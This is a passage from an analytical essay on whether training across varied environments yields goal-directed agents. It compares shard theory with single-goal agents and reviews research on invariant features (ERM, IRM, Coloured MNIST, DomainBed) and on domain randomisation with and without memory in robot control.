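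A commenter thinks the same component looks exactly like a bundle of shards. In a new game, the agent sees that everyone has a gun and is either red or blue. Shooting at the other team worked in similar games, so the agent tries that and watches what happens. It pursues checkmate in chess and tries to defeat the other team here. Both coincide with winning, but the agent need not represent them as instances of one thing. The real rule might be to stand still for 30 seconds, or to gather all the guns and burn them, but an agent that wanted to win would also have to discover such a rule by trial and error.

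Ruthenis asked what practical difference there is between these descriptions. The commenter answered with the example of animals, which eat, rest, flee from predators and look after their young, all of which tend to raise their genetic fitness. An animal that learned it could clone itself would find this enormously important if its goal were fitness, but would have no reason to act differently if its goals were food, rest and safety.

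A comparable test for the game-player would be to add a menu option that immediately records a win. An agent that pursues winning itself should take the option in every game, while an agent that pursues checkmate in chess and captured flags elsewhere should usually keep playing. Researchers would have to run the test before rewarding any use of the option, because a few rewards would teach either agent to choose it. The agent might also have learned to pursue the victory message that appears at the end of every game, which would be a single goal but only a proxy for winning.

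The agent's training record doesn't settle whether it has a single goal of winning or a different goal in each game. I suspect this depends a lot on how easily the agent can detect what the games have in common. If they all end with the same message or display a score in the same corner, one shared goal is very easy to represent. If winning looks completely different in each game, separate goals may be easier to learn, even after thousands of games.

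### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out shard theory in 2022, initially as an account of how people acquire values. A shard is a part of the agent's decision-making that reward has strengthened, and it tends to activate in circumstances like those where it formed. Several shards can be active at once, each making some actions or plans more likely and others less likely.

The simplest shards are close to reflexes. A commenter gives the example of a network that becomes more likely to move right whenever it detects a circle. If moving towards circles earns reward, the network scores well on R without representing R. Shards can become more sophisticated as the agent learns to predict the effects of its actions. A child who likes biscuits first grabs one in sight, later looks in the cupboard, and eventually mentions biscuits on the way to the shops.

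On this account, an agent can be robust because it has many shards that share a world model and can call the same heuristic generator. New environments may add shards or extend the range of existing ones, and the agent can become very capable as this happens. A commenter suggests that this arrangement could even be more compact than a wrapper-mind. If the network can tell from context that it should win a game of Go or write like a 4chan user, it may not need to store R as well. The commenter doesn't consider this decisive, partly because the agent's world model might already include R.

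The disagreement with Ruthenis is about whether an intelligent agent, once its shards have formed, would notice the common theme in its goals and adopt it as a single goal. A commenter argues that the agent has no reason to prefer the theme to the goals it already has. There may also be many ways to combine those goals, each favouring different shards. If the shards cannot converge on one, the agent keeps its separate goals. This is consistent with the result in *Selection Theorems* that an agent with internal state can have several utility functions.

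People are the main example on this side. Ruthenis agrees that they are not wrapper-minds and that they constantly change their aims. They plan at the level of "make coffee" and leave the muscle movements to habit. But Ruthenis says people can act like wrapper-minds for a while if something matters enough to them, such as earning a first million dollars. This example shows that general planning ability can coexist with shifting aims, but it is weaker evidence about systems that receive far more consistent rewards than people do.

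Shard theory can also become unfalsifiable in much the same way as Ruthenis's claim. If an agent pursues one thing in every context, a defender can always say that it has many shards that happen to push it toward the same thing. To avoid this, defenders have to specify in advance the contexts in which the shards should push the agent in different directions.

Shard theory gives only limited support to the view that robustness does not produce agency. A wall-follower does not plan, but a bundle of shards with a world model and a heuristic generator can plan very well, just as a person with a dozen conflicting motives can still organise a bank robbery. Shard theory is mainly an objection to the last inference in the chain, from planning to a fixed goal, and an agent without a fixed goal could still be dangerous.

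### Where the two sides expect different observations

Simple rules, a bundle of shards and a wrapper-mind could all earn high returns in training, so average return does not distinguish them. It is more informative to change something after training and watch how the agent responds, especially if it gets no new reward during the test. The table gives rough expectations, and its entries for shards assume that the shards share a planner.

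| Observation | Simple rules | Bundle of shards | One fixed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent learns that a familiar action now has a different effect | It acts as before unless its cues change | It makes a new plan if an active shard calls the planner | It makes a new plan |
| A new shortcut achieves the supposed goal without the usual steps | It ignores the shortcut | It mostly ignores the shortcut | It takes the shortcut |
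| Two aims conflict | The stronger cue decides | The trade-off changes with context | The same goal settles the conflict in every context |
| Researchers edit a representation of a goal inside the network | They find no such representation to edit | Behaviour changes in some contexts | Behaviour changes in every context |
| Developers add many new kinds of environment to training | The agent gains more rules, or one rule still covers everything | Motives multiply or broaden | Separate motives give way to one |

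## Whether averaging over environments favours invariant and coarse features

Both sides of the dispute accept that varied training changes which features of the input a system relies on. Researchers have mostly studied this in classifiers, which take an input such as a photograph and assign it a label. For a classifier, the averaged objective uses error instead of return, so training lowers the average error over examples from all the training environments. This is usually called empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

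A little noise in every training image shifts the classifier towards coarse features, the large-scale properties that small perturbations barely change. If some features' relation to the label changes between environments, training may shift the classifier towards invariant features, whose relation to the label stays the same. A feature can be coarse without being invariant. For example, the pasture behind a cow fills most of a photograph, so it remains detectable under a lot of noise, but it doesn't help the classifier recognise a cow on a beach.

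### Why noise favours coarse features

The effect of noise follows from a short calculation. Linear regression predicts a number y by multiplying each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adding up the results, and training picks the weights with the lowest average squared error. Suppose the training program adds fresh random noise to every input each time it uses an example, with mean zero and variance s. The noise shifts the prediction by an amount that averages zero and has nothing to do with the original error. On average, it therefore just adds its own square to the loss:

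expected loss = original loss + s · Σ wᵢ²

So training with noise works like a charge on large weights, known as ridge regression or Tikhonov regularisation.

The charge affects some features much more than others. Take features that are uncorrelated with each other and have mean zero. If a feature has variance v and its best weight without noise is w\*, changing the weight to w adds v(w − w\*)² to the original loss, while the noise adds sw². The total is smallest at

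w = w\* · v/(v + s)

With s = 1, a feature of variance 10 keeps 0.91 of its weight, and a feature of variance 0.1 keeps only 0.09.

Coarse features tend to have high variance. Suppose 100 pixels brighten and darken together, each with variance 0.1, and each pixel also has independent noise with variance 1. If we add the pixels and divide by 10, the shared signal has variance 10, while the noise still has variance 1. The signal in a lone pixel has a variance of only 0.1, against the same noise. Training with noise therefore leaves the reading of overall brightness almost intact and nearly removes the reading of the lone pixel.

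Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended the result to neural networks. For small noise, the penalty is on the squared slope of the network's output with respect to each input. In a linear model that slope is the weight, so the penalty reduces to the formula above. The extension relies on an approximation that fails for large noise. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (2021) derives a similar penalty for Gaussian noise as the number of noisy copies goes to infinity, though its analysis partly depends on a conjecture. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) restates the equivalence and describes the resulting function as flat near the training data.

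This insensitivity extends only to some disturbances. In the worked example, a disturbance to the lone pixel moves the output only 9% as much as before, but a disturbance to the general brightness still moves it 91% as much. Training with pixel noise should therefore do little to protect a classifier against dusk or thick fog, which change the whole picture.

The share of weight a feature keeps also does not depend on how well it predicts the label. For example, a medical classifier might be trained on scans from two hospitals, where a tumour appears as a few slightly brighter pixels and one hospital's scanner tints the entire image. If that hospital treats more cancer patients, noise will make the classifier rely less on the tumour and more on the tint.

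### When averaging removes a spurious feature

Coloured MNIST is the standard test case for invariant features. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues built it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The task is to classify each digit as 0–4 or 5–9. The researchers flipped the label in a random quarter of the images, so the digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time in every environment. They then coloured each digit red or green. Colour predicts the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment, where the relation is reversed.

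A classifier trained on pooled data from the two training environments does best by following colour, which is right 85% of the time. When colour and shape disagree, colour is still right in about 65% of cases. In the experiment, a network trained with ERM had an accuracy of 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test environment, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

The outcome changes if training includes environments where colour misleads. The table adds two hypothetical environments, in which colour is right 20% and 10% of the time, and gives the accuracy of three rules.

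| Rule | Colour right 90% | Colour right 80% | Colour right 20% | Colour right 10% | Average of first two | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow shape | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Follow colour | 90 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 85 | 50 |
| Follow colour in the first two, do the opposite in the others | 90 | 80 | 80 | 90 | 85 | 85 |

If the classifier cannot tell the environments apart, it can use only the first two rules. Colour then carries no information about the label over all four environments, so plain averaging selects shape.

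This result depends on giving the four environments equal weight. If the two reversed environments together make up a share p of the examples, following colour scores 85 − 70p percent. When p is below one in seven, this is higher than the score for following shape, so the best classifier still follows colour, although it fails badly in the reversed environments.

Even above that share, colour still influences a classifier that outputs probabilities. When p is 30%, colour is right 64% of the time overall. The best classifier always predicts the label that shape indicates, but with 84% confidence when colour agrees with shape and 63% when it doesn't. Colour has no influence only if it is right exactly half the time.

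The third rule becomes available if something in the image reveals the environment. Suppose every image from the reversed environments has a thin black border. A classifier can then read colour one way without the border and the other way with it, and score 85%, 10 points more than the invariant rule. The averaged objective therefore selects against invariance. Adding more environments of either kind would not make it favour shape as long as the border remained reliable. An adaptive policy can similarly use its own history to identify its environment.

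The first inference in the chain, from varied training to invariant features, therefore requires two conditions. The spurious feature must be misleading often enough that relying on it does more harm than good, and the system must be unable to tell where the feature will be misleading.

### Looking for what stays the same

In the original version of Coloured MNIST, colour is right 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, while shape is right 75% of the time in both. Colour is more accurate in each environment, so no weighting of the environments would make ERM prefer shape. Only shape is equally accurate in both, but ERM cannot use this difference. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) notes that the average error across environments is the same as the error on a single mixture of them, and that the mixture does not record which environment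 each example came from.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) developed invariant causal prediction in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. The method takes data from several settings, such as different experiments, and keeps every model whose predictions are equally accurate in all of them. With high probability, the causal model will be among those kept, because the way causes produce an effect should stay the same when other things change.

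A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows why. They use three abstract variables, which could stand for rainfall, a river's level and the reading on a river gauge. Rainfall raises the river, which raises the gauge reading. The task is to predict the river's level in two environments, one with more variable weather than the other.

| Prediction uses | Weights in the steadier environment | Weights in the more variable environment |
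|---|---|---|
| Rainfall only | 1 | 1 |
| Gauge only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Both | 0.09 on rainfall, 0.91 on the gauge | 0.05 on rainfall, 0.95 on the gauge |

Only a predictor that uses rainfall alone has the same weight in both environments. ERM would rely heavily on the gauge, which is the better predictor in training. But if someone damages the gauge and it sticks at a million, any prediction that relies on it becomes useless, while the prediction from rainfall is as good as before.

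Invariant causal prediction searches through subsets of the variables, and the number of subsets doubles with each added variable. Twenty variables have about a million subsets, and a photograph has many thousands of pixels. Pixels are also poor candidates for causes, since causation happens between the things in the picture. The method also requires the whole distribution of the errors to stay the same across environments, so it would reject even rainfall in the river example, where the errors are larger in the more variable environment.

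Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, was Arjovsky and colleagues' attempt to get round these limits by having a network learn its own features. One part of the network, Φ, turns the input into features, and another part, w, turns the features into a prediction. Writing L_e for the average loss in environment e, the objective is

minimise Σ L_e(w∘Φ) over the training environments,

subject to w being the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every one of them.

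Coloured MNIST illustrates the constraint if the two labels are coded as +1 and −1 and the loss is squared error. The best prediction from colour alone is ±0.8 in the environment where colour matches the label 90% of the time and ±0.6 where it matches 80% of the time. No single w gives both, so colour violates the constraint. The best prediction from shape is ±0.5 in both environments, so shape satisfies it. A network that always predicts 0 also satisfies the constraint, but minimising the loss rules it out.

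That constraint is hard to enforce during training. The practical version fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty instead:

Σ [ L_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of L_e(w·Φ) in w, at w = 1)² ]

The slope shows whether scaling all the predictions up or down would lower the loss in environment e, and λ sets the weight of the penalty for a nonzero slope. A classifier that relies on colour incurs this penalty because raising its confidence would reduce the loss in one environment, while lowering its confidence would reduce the loss in the other.

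On Coloured MNIST, this raised test accuracy from 17.1% to 66.9% but lowered training accuracy to 70.8%. A classifier given only greyscale images scored 73.0% in the test environment, and the best possible score for an invariant rule is 75%.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that the researchers chose IRM's settings by their performance in all three environments, including the test environment, and chose ERM's arbitrarily. A developer preparing for unknown conditions couldn't tune IRM this way, because they would have no test environment. According to *Fishr* (2021), IRM's settings came from a random search over 50 trials, with λ at about 91,257.

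### How many environments it takes

IRM can fail when there are too few environments to expose every spurious feature. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyse a model with d spurious features and unlimited data from each environment. If the input is a linear mixture of the features and the classifier is also linear, IRM finds the correct invariant classifier when there are more than d environments, except in degenerate cases. With d or fewer environments, IRM selects a classifier that uses spurious features and has a lower training error than the correct one.

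The reason is that two changing features can have a constant sum. Suppose the cow photographs have two spurious features, a green background and bright sunlight. In the first environment, the background points towards "cow" with strength 3 and the sunlight with strength 1. In the second, the strengths are 1 and 3. Their sum has strength 4 in both environments, so it passes IRM's test if the features are equally noisy everywhere. In a new environment with strengths of −3 and −1, the sum has strength −4 and points away from "cow" just as strongly.

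A third training environment with strengths 2 and 5 would rule out the sum, because its strength there would be 7 instead of 4. No other combination of the two features would have the same strength in all three environments either. But a third environment with strengths 2 and 2 would not rule out the sum, since its strength would still be 4.

This requirement is hard to meet for photographs, which could have hundreds of spurious features, while the usual research datasets have about half a dozen environments or fewer. Simulators can meet it more easily because they can generate millions of environments, provided that these differ in enough independent ways.

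Rosenfeld and colleagues' result for non-linear classifiers is more pessimistic. They construct a classifier that draws a boundary around the inputs typical of each training environment. It uses only invariant features inside these boundaries and behaves like ERM outside them. With many spurious features, almost all training examples fall inside the boundaries, so the classifier looks almost perfectly invariant in training. In a sufficiently different environment, nearly all inputs fall outside, and if the spurious relations reverse there, the classifier's accuracy can drop almost to zero.

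Gradient descent might not find such a classifier, but its existence shows that a model can score almost perfectly on IRM's penalised objective and still have almost no invariance elsewhere. The remedy is to train on environments that cover nearly the whole range of possibilities, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect plain averaging to do just as well in that case.

### When the test for invariance is too weak

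Kamath and colleagues found a different problem with the practical version of IRM. In their example, shape is right 90% of the time everywhere, and colour is right 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments. Shape is the better guide in both, so this should be an easier problem than the original. They then reversed colour so that it was right only 10% of the time, and calculated the squared-error loss of the ideal solutions:

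| Classifier | Loss when colour reverses |
|---|---|
| Truly invariant rule (shape only) | 0.18 |
| ERM | 0.28 |
| Practical IRM, with the penalty fully enforced | 0.38 |
| Always predict 0 | 0.50 |

The practical version of IRM relies on colour more than ERM does. Its penalty measures only whether scaling all the predictions would reduce the loss, and some mixtures of shape and colour incur no penalty in any environment. Adding training environments makes no difference as long as colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in each. All the classifiers except the last still predict the label that shape indicates, so relying on colour distorts their confidence but doesn't reduce their accuracy. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on images, IRM did about as badly as ERM, rather than worse.

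Sampling error also causes problems, because a feature that is exactly invariant in the world will look slightly variable in a finite dataset. Kamath and colleagues took three environments where IRM finds the right rule and changed the error rates slightly, for example from 25% to 24.5% for shape. With the penalty fully enforced, the only remaining solution was to always predict 0. A smaller penalty weight λ avoids this, but there is no principled way to choose it.

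Some of their results are positive. If the environments form a family that varies smoothly enough, in a precise mathematical sense, almost any two of them are enough to identify every true invariance in the family. If the family is only continuous, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough, because a relationship that holds across all of them can change outside the range they cover. The number of training environments seems to matter less than how they relate to the ones left out.

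### Comparisons with plain averaging

Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers who proposed IRM, later compared such methods using DomainBed, a testbed they introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). DomainBed has seven image datasets, each divided into environments such as photographs, sketches and cartoons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks with nine methods, each time hiding one environment for testing.

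They also varied whether they chose each method's settings by accuracy in the training environments, in training environments held out one at a time, or in the test environment itself. Test-environment accuracy is unavailable in practice. The table gives average test accuracy in percent.

| Settings chosen by accuracy in | Coloured MNIST: ERM | Coloured MNIST: IRM | All seven datasets: ERM | All seven datasets: IRM |
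|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| Held-out training environments | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Test environment | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

No method beat ERM's average by more than a percentage point under any of these rules. IRM clearly outperformed ERM only on Coloured MNIST, and only when settings were tuned on the test environment. Without that dataset, ERM averaged about 70.7% under the same rule and IRM about 69%.

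Plain averaging (ERM) doesn't always find invariant features by itself, and it fails to on Coloured MNIST. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports results for each environment separately. With colour reversed, ERM scored 21.1% and IRM 21.5%, while the paper's own method reached 59.9%. In the other six datasets, the relation between image and label probably doesn't change, since a cartoon dog is still a dog. These datasets test whether a classifier copes with an unfamiliar appearance, but provide little evidence about what happens when a useful cue reverses.

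*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests why the special methods did poorly. Adding a penalty for variation can raise the ordinary training error, which may harm performance in new environments more than the invariance helps. The paper proposes reducing the penalty only as far as possible without raising the training error. This limits the remedy in cases like Coloured MNIST, where the invariant rule has a higher training error by design.

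These comparisons are several years old and used image networks that are small by current standards, but later work has been broadly consistent with them. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reports averages of 63.3% for ERM and 61.6% for IRM on five of the DomainBed datasets. *Moment Alignment* (2025) still describes ERM as the standard baseline. It also cites a 2023 result that a related approach, making training gradients agree across environments, does not guarantee low error in a new environment.

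The DomainBed numbers are weak evidence about language models in either direction. Cheng et al. (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, say that researchers designed IRM and related methods mainly to classify images and tables, and that nobody had adapted them to text generation with LoRA, a technique that fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights.

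### Removing features on purpose

A developer who knows which feature is spurious can vary it through data augmentation, which alters training images at random while keeping their labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this "feature removal", because the more a developer applies a transformation, the less the classifier's output depends on it. They randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured images in every dataset except the two based on MNIST, and turned 10% of them grey. They list this, a larger network and careful tuning among the likely reasons their version of ERM beat all previously published results.

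Augmentation has the same effect as the four-environment version of Coloured MNIST, but is more thorough. If the training program recolours each digit at random, colour predicts the label correctly half the time and carries no information about the original environment, so a classifier cannot learn to use colour differently in different environments. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports that IRM did no better than ERM on another coloured version of MNIST, while a classifier that saw only greyscale images worked perfectly.

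The same reasoning applies to style. Robert Geirhos and colleagues, cited by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, found that standard image networks rely heavily on texture, and that relying more on shape improves both accuracy and robustness. Repainting each training image in a random style would weaken the link between texture and label while leaving most outlines in place. Pixel noise, by contrast, removes fine detail whether or not that detail is spurious.

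How well augmentation works depends on what the developer chooses to vary. Random recolouring helps a classifier recognise digits but ruins one meant to identify ripe tomatoes. Flipping images is harmless when the task is to recognise cows, but not when it is to tell b from d. The resulting invariance reflects the developer's knowledge of the task, so it is poor evidence that training on varied environments produces invariance without the developer's help.

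### Invariance without a goal

A classifier can have every invariance described here and still pursue no goal. For example, a digit classifier that responds only to shape, ignoring colour and noise, could control a mechanical arm that drops low digits in the left tray and high digits in the right one. If someone swapped the trays, the arm would still drop low digits on the left, which would now be the wrong tray. A system with the goal of sorting the digits would correct for the swap. This one maps an image to a movement, and no amount of extra variety in the images would change that, because its training error never depends on where the digits end up.

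Someone who expects training to produce agents could reply that reinforcement learning is different because the outcome affects the score. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper by suggesting a related approach, treating episodes as environments and learning policies from the part of behaviour that leads to reward in all of them. In Ruthenis's boat-racing example, the winning condition would be the invariant feature, so training would favour a policy that can detect it.

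That is a real step towards what Ruthenis needs, but a policy can detect a feature without having it as a goal. A policy that recognises the finish line in any race might use that ability to compare plans, or it might just turn towards the line whenever it comes into view. The feature could also be only a proxy for winning, like the sum of background and sunlight in the cow example.

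## Whether domain randomisation yields a fixed policy or an adaptive one

The digit-sorting arm responds to a digit's shape and ignores everything else about the image. A robot trained by domain randomisation can likewise learn to ignore the factors that vary, or it can learn to use the first few seconds of each episode to work out what kind of environment it is in. Maximising average performance across environments can favour either policy, depending mainly on whether the varied factor changes the best action and whether the robot can remember what has happened so far.

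### Variation that leaves the right answer unchanged

Lighting does not affect where a box is, so randomising it works like randomly recolouring the digits. According to *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021), training favours predictions that ignore the variation whenever the correct answer does not depend on it.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used domain randomisation to train networks that find an object on a table from a single camera image. All the training images came from a simulator that gave every surface a random colour, gradient or checker pattern, moved the camera and lights, and added up to ten distracting objects. The scenes looked nothing like a real room. On 480 photographs of a real table, the networks located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average,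 compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using two of the networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

The networks became insensitive only to the features the simulator had varied. Networks trained without distracting objects had an average error of 7.2 cm when such objects were on the real table, compared with 1.8 cm for the full method. Accuracy also fell considerably when training images used fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures.

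In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) measured how this insensitivity affects accuracy in a network that estimates a cube's orientation from three cameras. Without randomisation, the network's error was about 4° in simulation and 129° in reality, roughly what random guessing would give. Randomisation raised the error in simulation to 6.5° but reduced the error in reality to 7.8°, which made the network usable outside the simulator.

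These networks had no memory, so they could not have adapted during an episode even if training had rewarded it. Their success shows that a fixed rule is enough when the varied factors do not affect the answer.

### Variation that changes the best action

Friction differs from lighting because it affects how hard a robot should push. A small invented example shows what training favours in such cases. An agent has three actions. Left gives a reward of 1 in environment A and 0 in B, right gives 1 in B and 0 in A, and a safe action gives 0.6 in both. Each episode takes place in A or B with equal probability, and the agent cannot see which.

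In a one-step episode, the safe action earns 0.6 and either of the others earns 0.5 on average. In a longer episode, an agent with memory can try left once, see the reward, and then take whichever action is best for the remaining steps. Trying left loses one point in B and none in A, which averages to half a point.

| Steps in the episode | Always safe | Always left | Try left, then adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
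| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 60 | 50 | 99.5 |

An agent without memory faces the same choice at every step. Any mixture of left and right earns it 0.5 per step on average, so the safe action is best however long the episode lasts. The same averaged objective over the same two environments therefore trains an agent without memory to act the same way in both, but trains an agent with memory to infer which one it is in, as long as the episode has at least two steps. If a lamp in the room revealed the environment, an agent without memory could identify it by looking at the lamp, as the classifier did with the black border.

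In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent can see everything about the current state that affects what happens next, so the best policy needs no memory. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent cannot see part of the state, and past observations may contain clues about it. Domain randomisation creates a POMDP even if each simulated world is an MDP, because the agent does not know which world it is in.

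### The uncertainty that training leaves behind

Hidden variation can also arise without deliberate randomisation. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map. Training favours the map, because the robot can learn to read every map of the training zoos perfectly. But it may misread the map of a new zoo, and if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows is better.

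The new map does show where the otters are, but the robot isn't certain how to read it. Ghosh and colleagues model this uncertainty as an epistemic POMDP, where "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from the agent's limited knowledge. Each episode begins by drawing one environment from those consistent with the training data, according to their probability. The agent sees its current state but not which environment it is in. If the probabilities are right, a policy's expected return in this POMDP equals its expected return after training. The best policy generally depends on the episode's history, because each observation can rule out some environments.

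Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea with a guessing game. An agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its label until it is right or has made 20 guesses, losing a point for each wrong guess. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on 10,000 images, learned to repeat its first guess even when it was wrong. Two variants did better on new images. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other tried the labels in order of likelihood.

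Suppose an agent has up to 20 guesses to label an image that is a shirt with probability 64% and a coat with probability 36%. An agent that always answers "shirt" averages 7.2 wrong guesses. The best agent without memory guesses at random, saying "shirt" 57% of the time, and averages about 0.96. An agent that remembers its first guess can say "shirt" and then "coat", which averages 0.36.

All three versions in the experiment scored equally well on the training images. An agent that has learned every training label never needs a second guess, so training doesn't teach it what to do after a mistake. So adding more environments favours adaptation only if the agent cannot already tell them apart during training. A simulator that draws a new friction value for each episode and doesn't reveal it meets this condition, while a fixed set of recognisable game levels may not.

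Ghosh and colleagues also trained four linked policies on overlapping samples of video game levels and combined them into one. With 200 training levels per game, the combined policy clearly beat a standard method on new levels in three of four games. It had no explicit way to work out which environment it was in. It could still take any action that at least one of the four policies favoured, which is closer to hedging than to adaptation. Better performance on new levels is therefore not enough to show that a policy adapts.

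### Pushing a puck with and without memory

The best-known robot experiments on this question compare policies with and without memory. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a robot arm in simulation to push a puck to a target on a table. The simulator randomised 95 physical parameters, including the friction of the puck (from 0.1 to 5) and the mass of each part of the arm (from a quarter to four times its usual value). These values stayed the same throughout each episode of about four seconds, and the policy did not receive them as input.

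One policy used an LSTM, a network that updates its memory at every step. Another received the last eight states and actions, covering about a third of a second, but had no memory. The remaining two received only the current state, and one of them was trained without randomisation.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 91% | 89% | 28 |
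| Last eight states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Current state only | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Current state only, no randomisation | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Randomisation raised real-world success from zero to 67% for a policy without memory. Such a policy receives only the current state, but that includes the puck's position and speed. If the puck stops short, the policy can push it again without estimating friction. This kind of feedback makes a fixed policy much more robust.

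The LSTM did better still on the real arm, but the evidence for this is weaker than the 22-point difference suggests. With 28 and 12 trials, that difference is only about one and a half standard errors. The LSTM also did better in simulation, where it learned faster too.

Memory did not compensate for variation that was missing from training. When Peng and colleagues kept the delay between actions fixed in the simulator, the LSTM's success on the real arm fell to 29%. When they fixed the puck's friction instead, it fell to 48%. The LSTM policy trained with full randomisation succeeded 91% of the time with a packet of crisps stuck to the bottom of the puck. This result doesn't show whether the policy identified the new surface or used a way of pushing that suits many surfaces.

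### The Rubik's cube hand

Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI looked for adaptation directly. They trained a five-fingered robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, using an LSTM policy and a simulator with increasingly varied physics. They hypothesised that once a network with memory can no longer store a solution for every environment, it should learn to adjust its behaviour during the episode. This resembles Ruthenis's memory argument.

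Automatic domain randomisation starts with a single environment. The training program repeatedly sets one parameter, such as the cube's size, to the edge of its current range and measures how well the policy performs there. It widens the range if the policy performs well and narrows it if the policy performs badly.

The clearest comparison used a simpler task, turning a block to a series of requested orientations. Two policies trained for about 14 days with the same settings, except that one used manually chosen randomisation ranges and the other used automatic ranges. In simulation, the policy with manual ranges averaged 42.5 successes in a row and the one with automatic ranges averaged 40.5, out of a maximum of 50. On the real hand, over ten trials each, they averaged 2.7 and 13.3 respectively, a difference that the simulator scores did not predict.

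The full cube task required 43 successful moves (26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube). The best policy was trained for several months, and the cube policies together accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience over the whole project. With sensors inside the cube reporting the angles of its faces, the hand completed half the sequence in six of ten trials and all of it in two. With cameras alone, it completed half in two trials and never completed all of it. A policy trained with hand-chosen randomisation ranges averaged 1.8 moves.

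Akkaya and colleagues then tested for adaptation in simulation by asking the policy for 50 flips in a row. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later ones took about 4. A policy might speed up just because the cube settles into a better position, so they also intervened after the tenth and thirtieth flips:

- Erasing the policy's memory made it slower at first, and then it sped up again. The physics had not changed, so the slowdown came from the loss of stored information.
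- Changing the physics while leaving the memory intact also made it slower, and caused more failures than erasing the memory. The policy was probably still acting on information about the old physics.
- Disabling a random joint caused a jump in failures, followed by a gradual recovery. The policy never did as well as one whose joint had been broken from the start.

The memory test does not show what kind of information the LSTM had stored. An LSTM may hold short-term information, such as how the cube has just been moving, as well as lasting information about the physics, and losing either could slow the policy down. To find out what the memory contained, the researchers trained a separate small network to predict from it whether the simulated cube was larger or smaller than average. The network's accuracy was little better than chance at the start of an episode but later rose above 80%, although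 the policy had not been explicitly trained to record the cube's size.

Policies trained with wider randomisation seemed to store more of this information. After 4.8 seconds of the block task, accuracy at reading the block's size rose from 68% for the narrowest range to 83% for the widest. The hypothesis predicts this trend, but the wider ranges also came with more training, because the method widens them as the policy improves. The result therefore doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of extra training.

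### How much memory can save

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) analyses the real-world regret of the best possible policy under domain randomisation, in particular how quickly that regret grows with H, the number of steps in an episode.

In the three-action example, the safe policy loses 0.4 at every step, which comes to 4 after ten steps and 400 after a thousand. The adaptive policy loses at most 1, however long the episode is. The general results have a similar pattern:

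| Simulated environments | Loss of the best policy with memory |
|---|---|
| A finite set, each pair clearly different somewhere | Grows at most like (log H)³ |
| A finite set, some possibly very similar | Grows at most like √H |
| An infinite set, with enough environments close to the real one | Grows at most like √H, plus an error for imperfect matches |
| Environments where some mistakes are irreversible | Can grow in proportion to H |

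Ignoring constants, a loss that grows like √H over H steps is 100 points over 10,000 steps, or an average of 0.01 points per step. Without memory, the loss can grow in proportion to H in the worst case, because the policy can't identify which environment it is in.

The proof starts by constructing a policy that learns about its environment and then acts accordingly. Suppose this policy loses at most C in each of M equally likely environments, so its total loss is at most MC. The policy with the lowest average loss cannot have a larger total. Even if its entire loss fell in one environment, it would lose at most MC there, so the guarantee for any single environment weakens as M grows.

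The theorems assume that the real world is one of the simulated environments and that training finds the best policy. Neither assumption holds exactly for a robot. Chen and colleagues also prove nothing about how the best policy works internally. It must do nearly as well as a policy that identifies its environment, but it need not contain a separate estimate of friction or mass.

*Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) studies linear control, where simple formulas describe how a system moves. For some collections of systems, no fixed linear rule based only on the current state can keep every system stable, but a linear rule that also uses a short stretch of history can. That rule can apply the same weights in every episode, much as subtracting the last position from the current one gives a speed every time. So a policy can need history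 without doing anything much like identifying its environment, which is why the tests on the cube policy's memory are more informative than its success rate.

### Approaching the best possible inference

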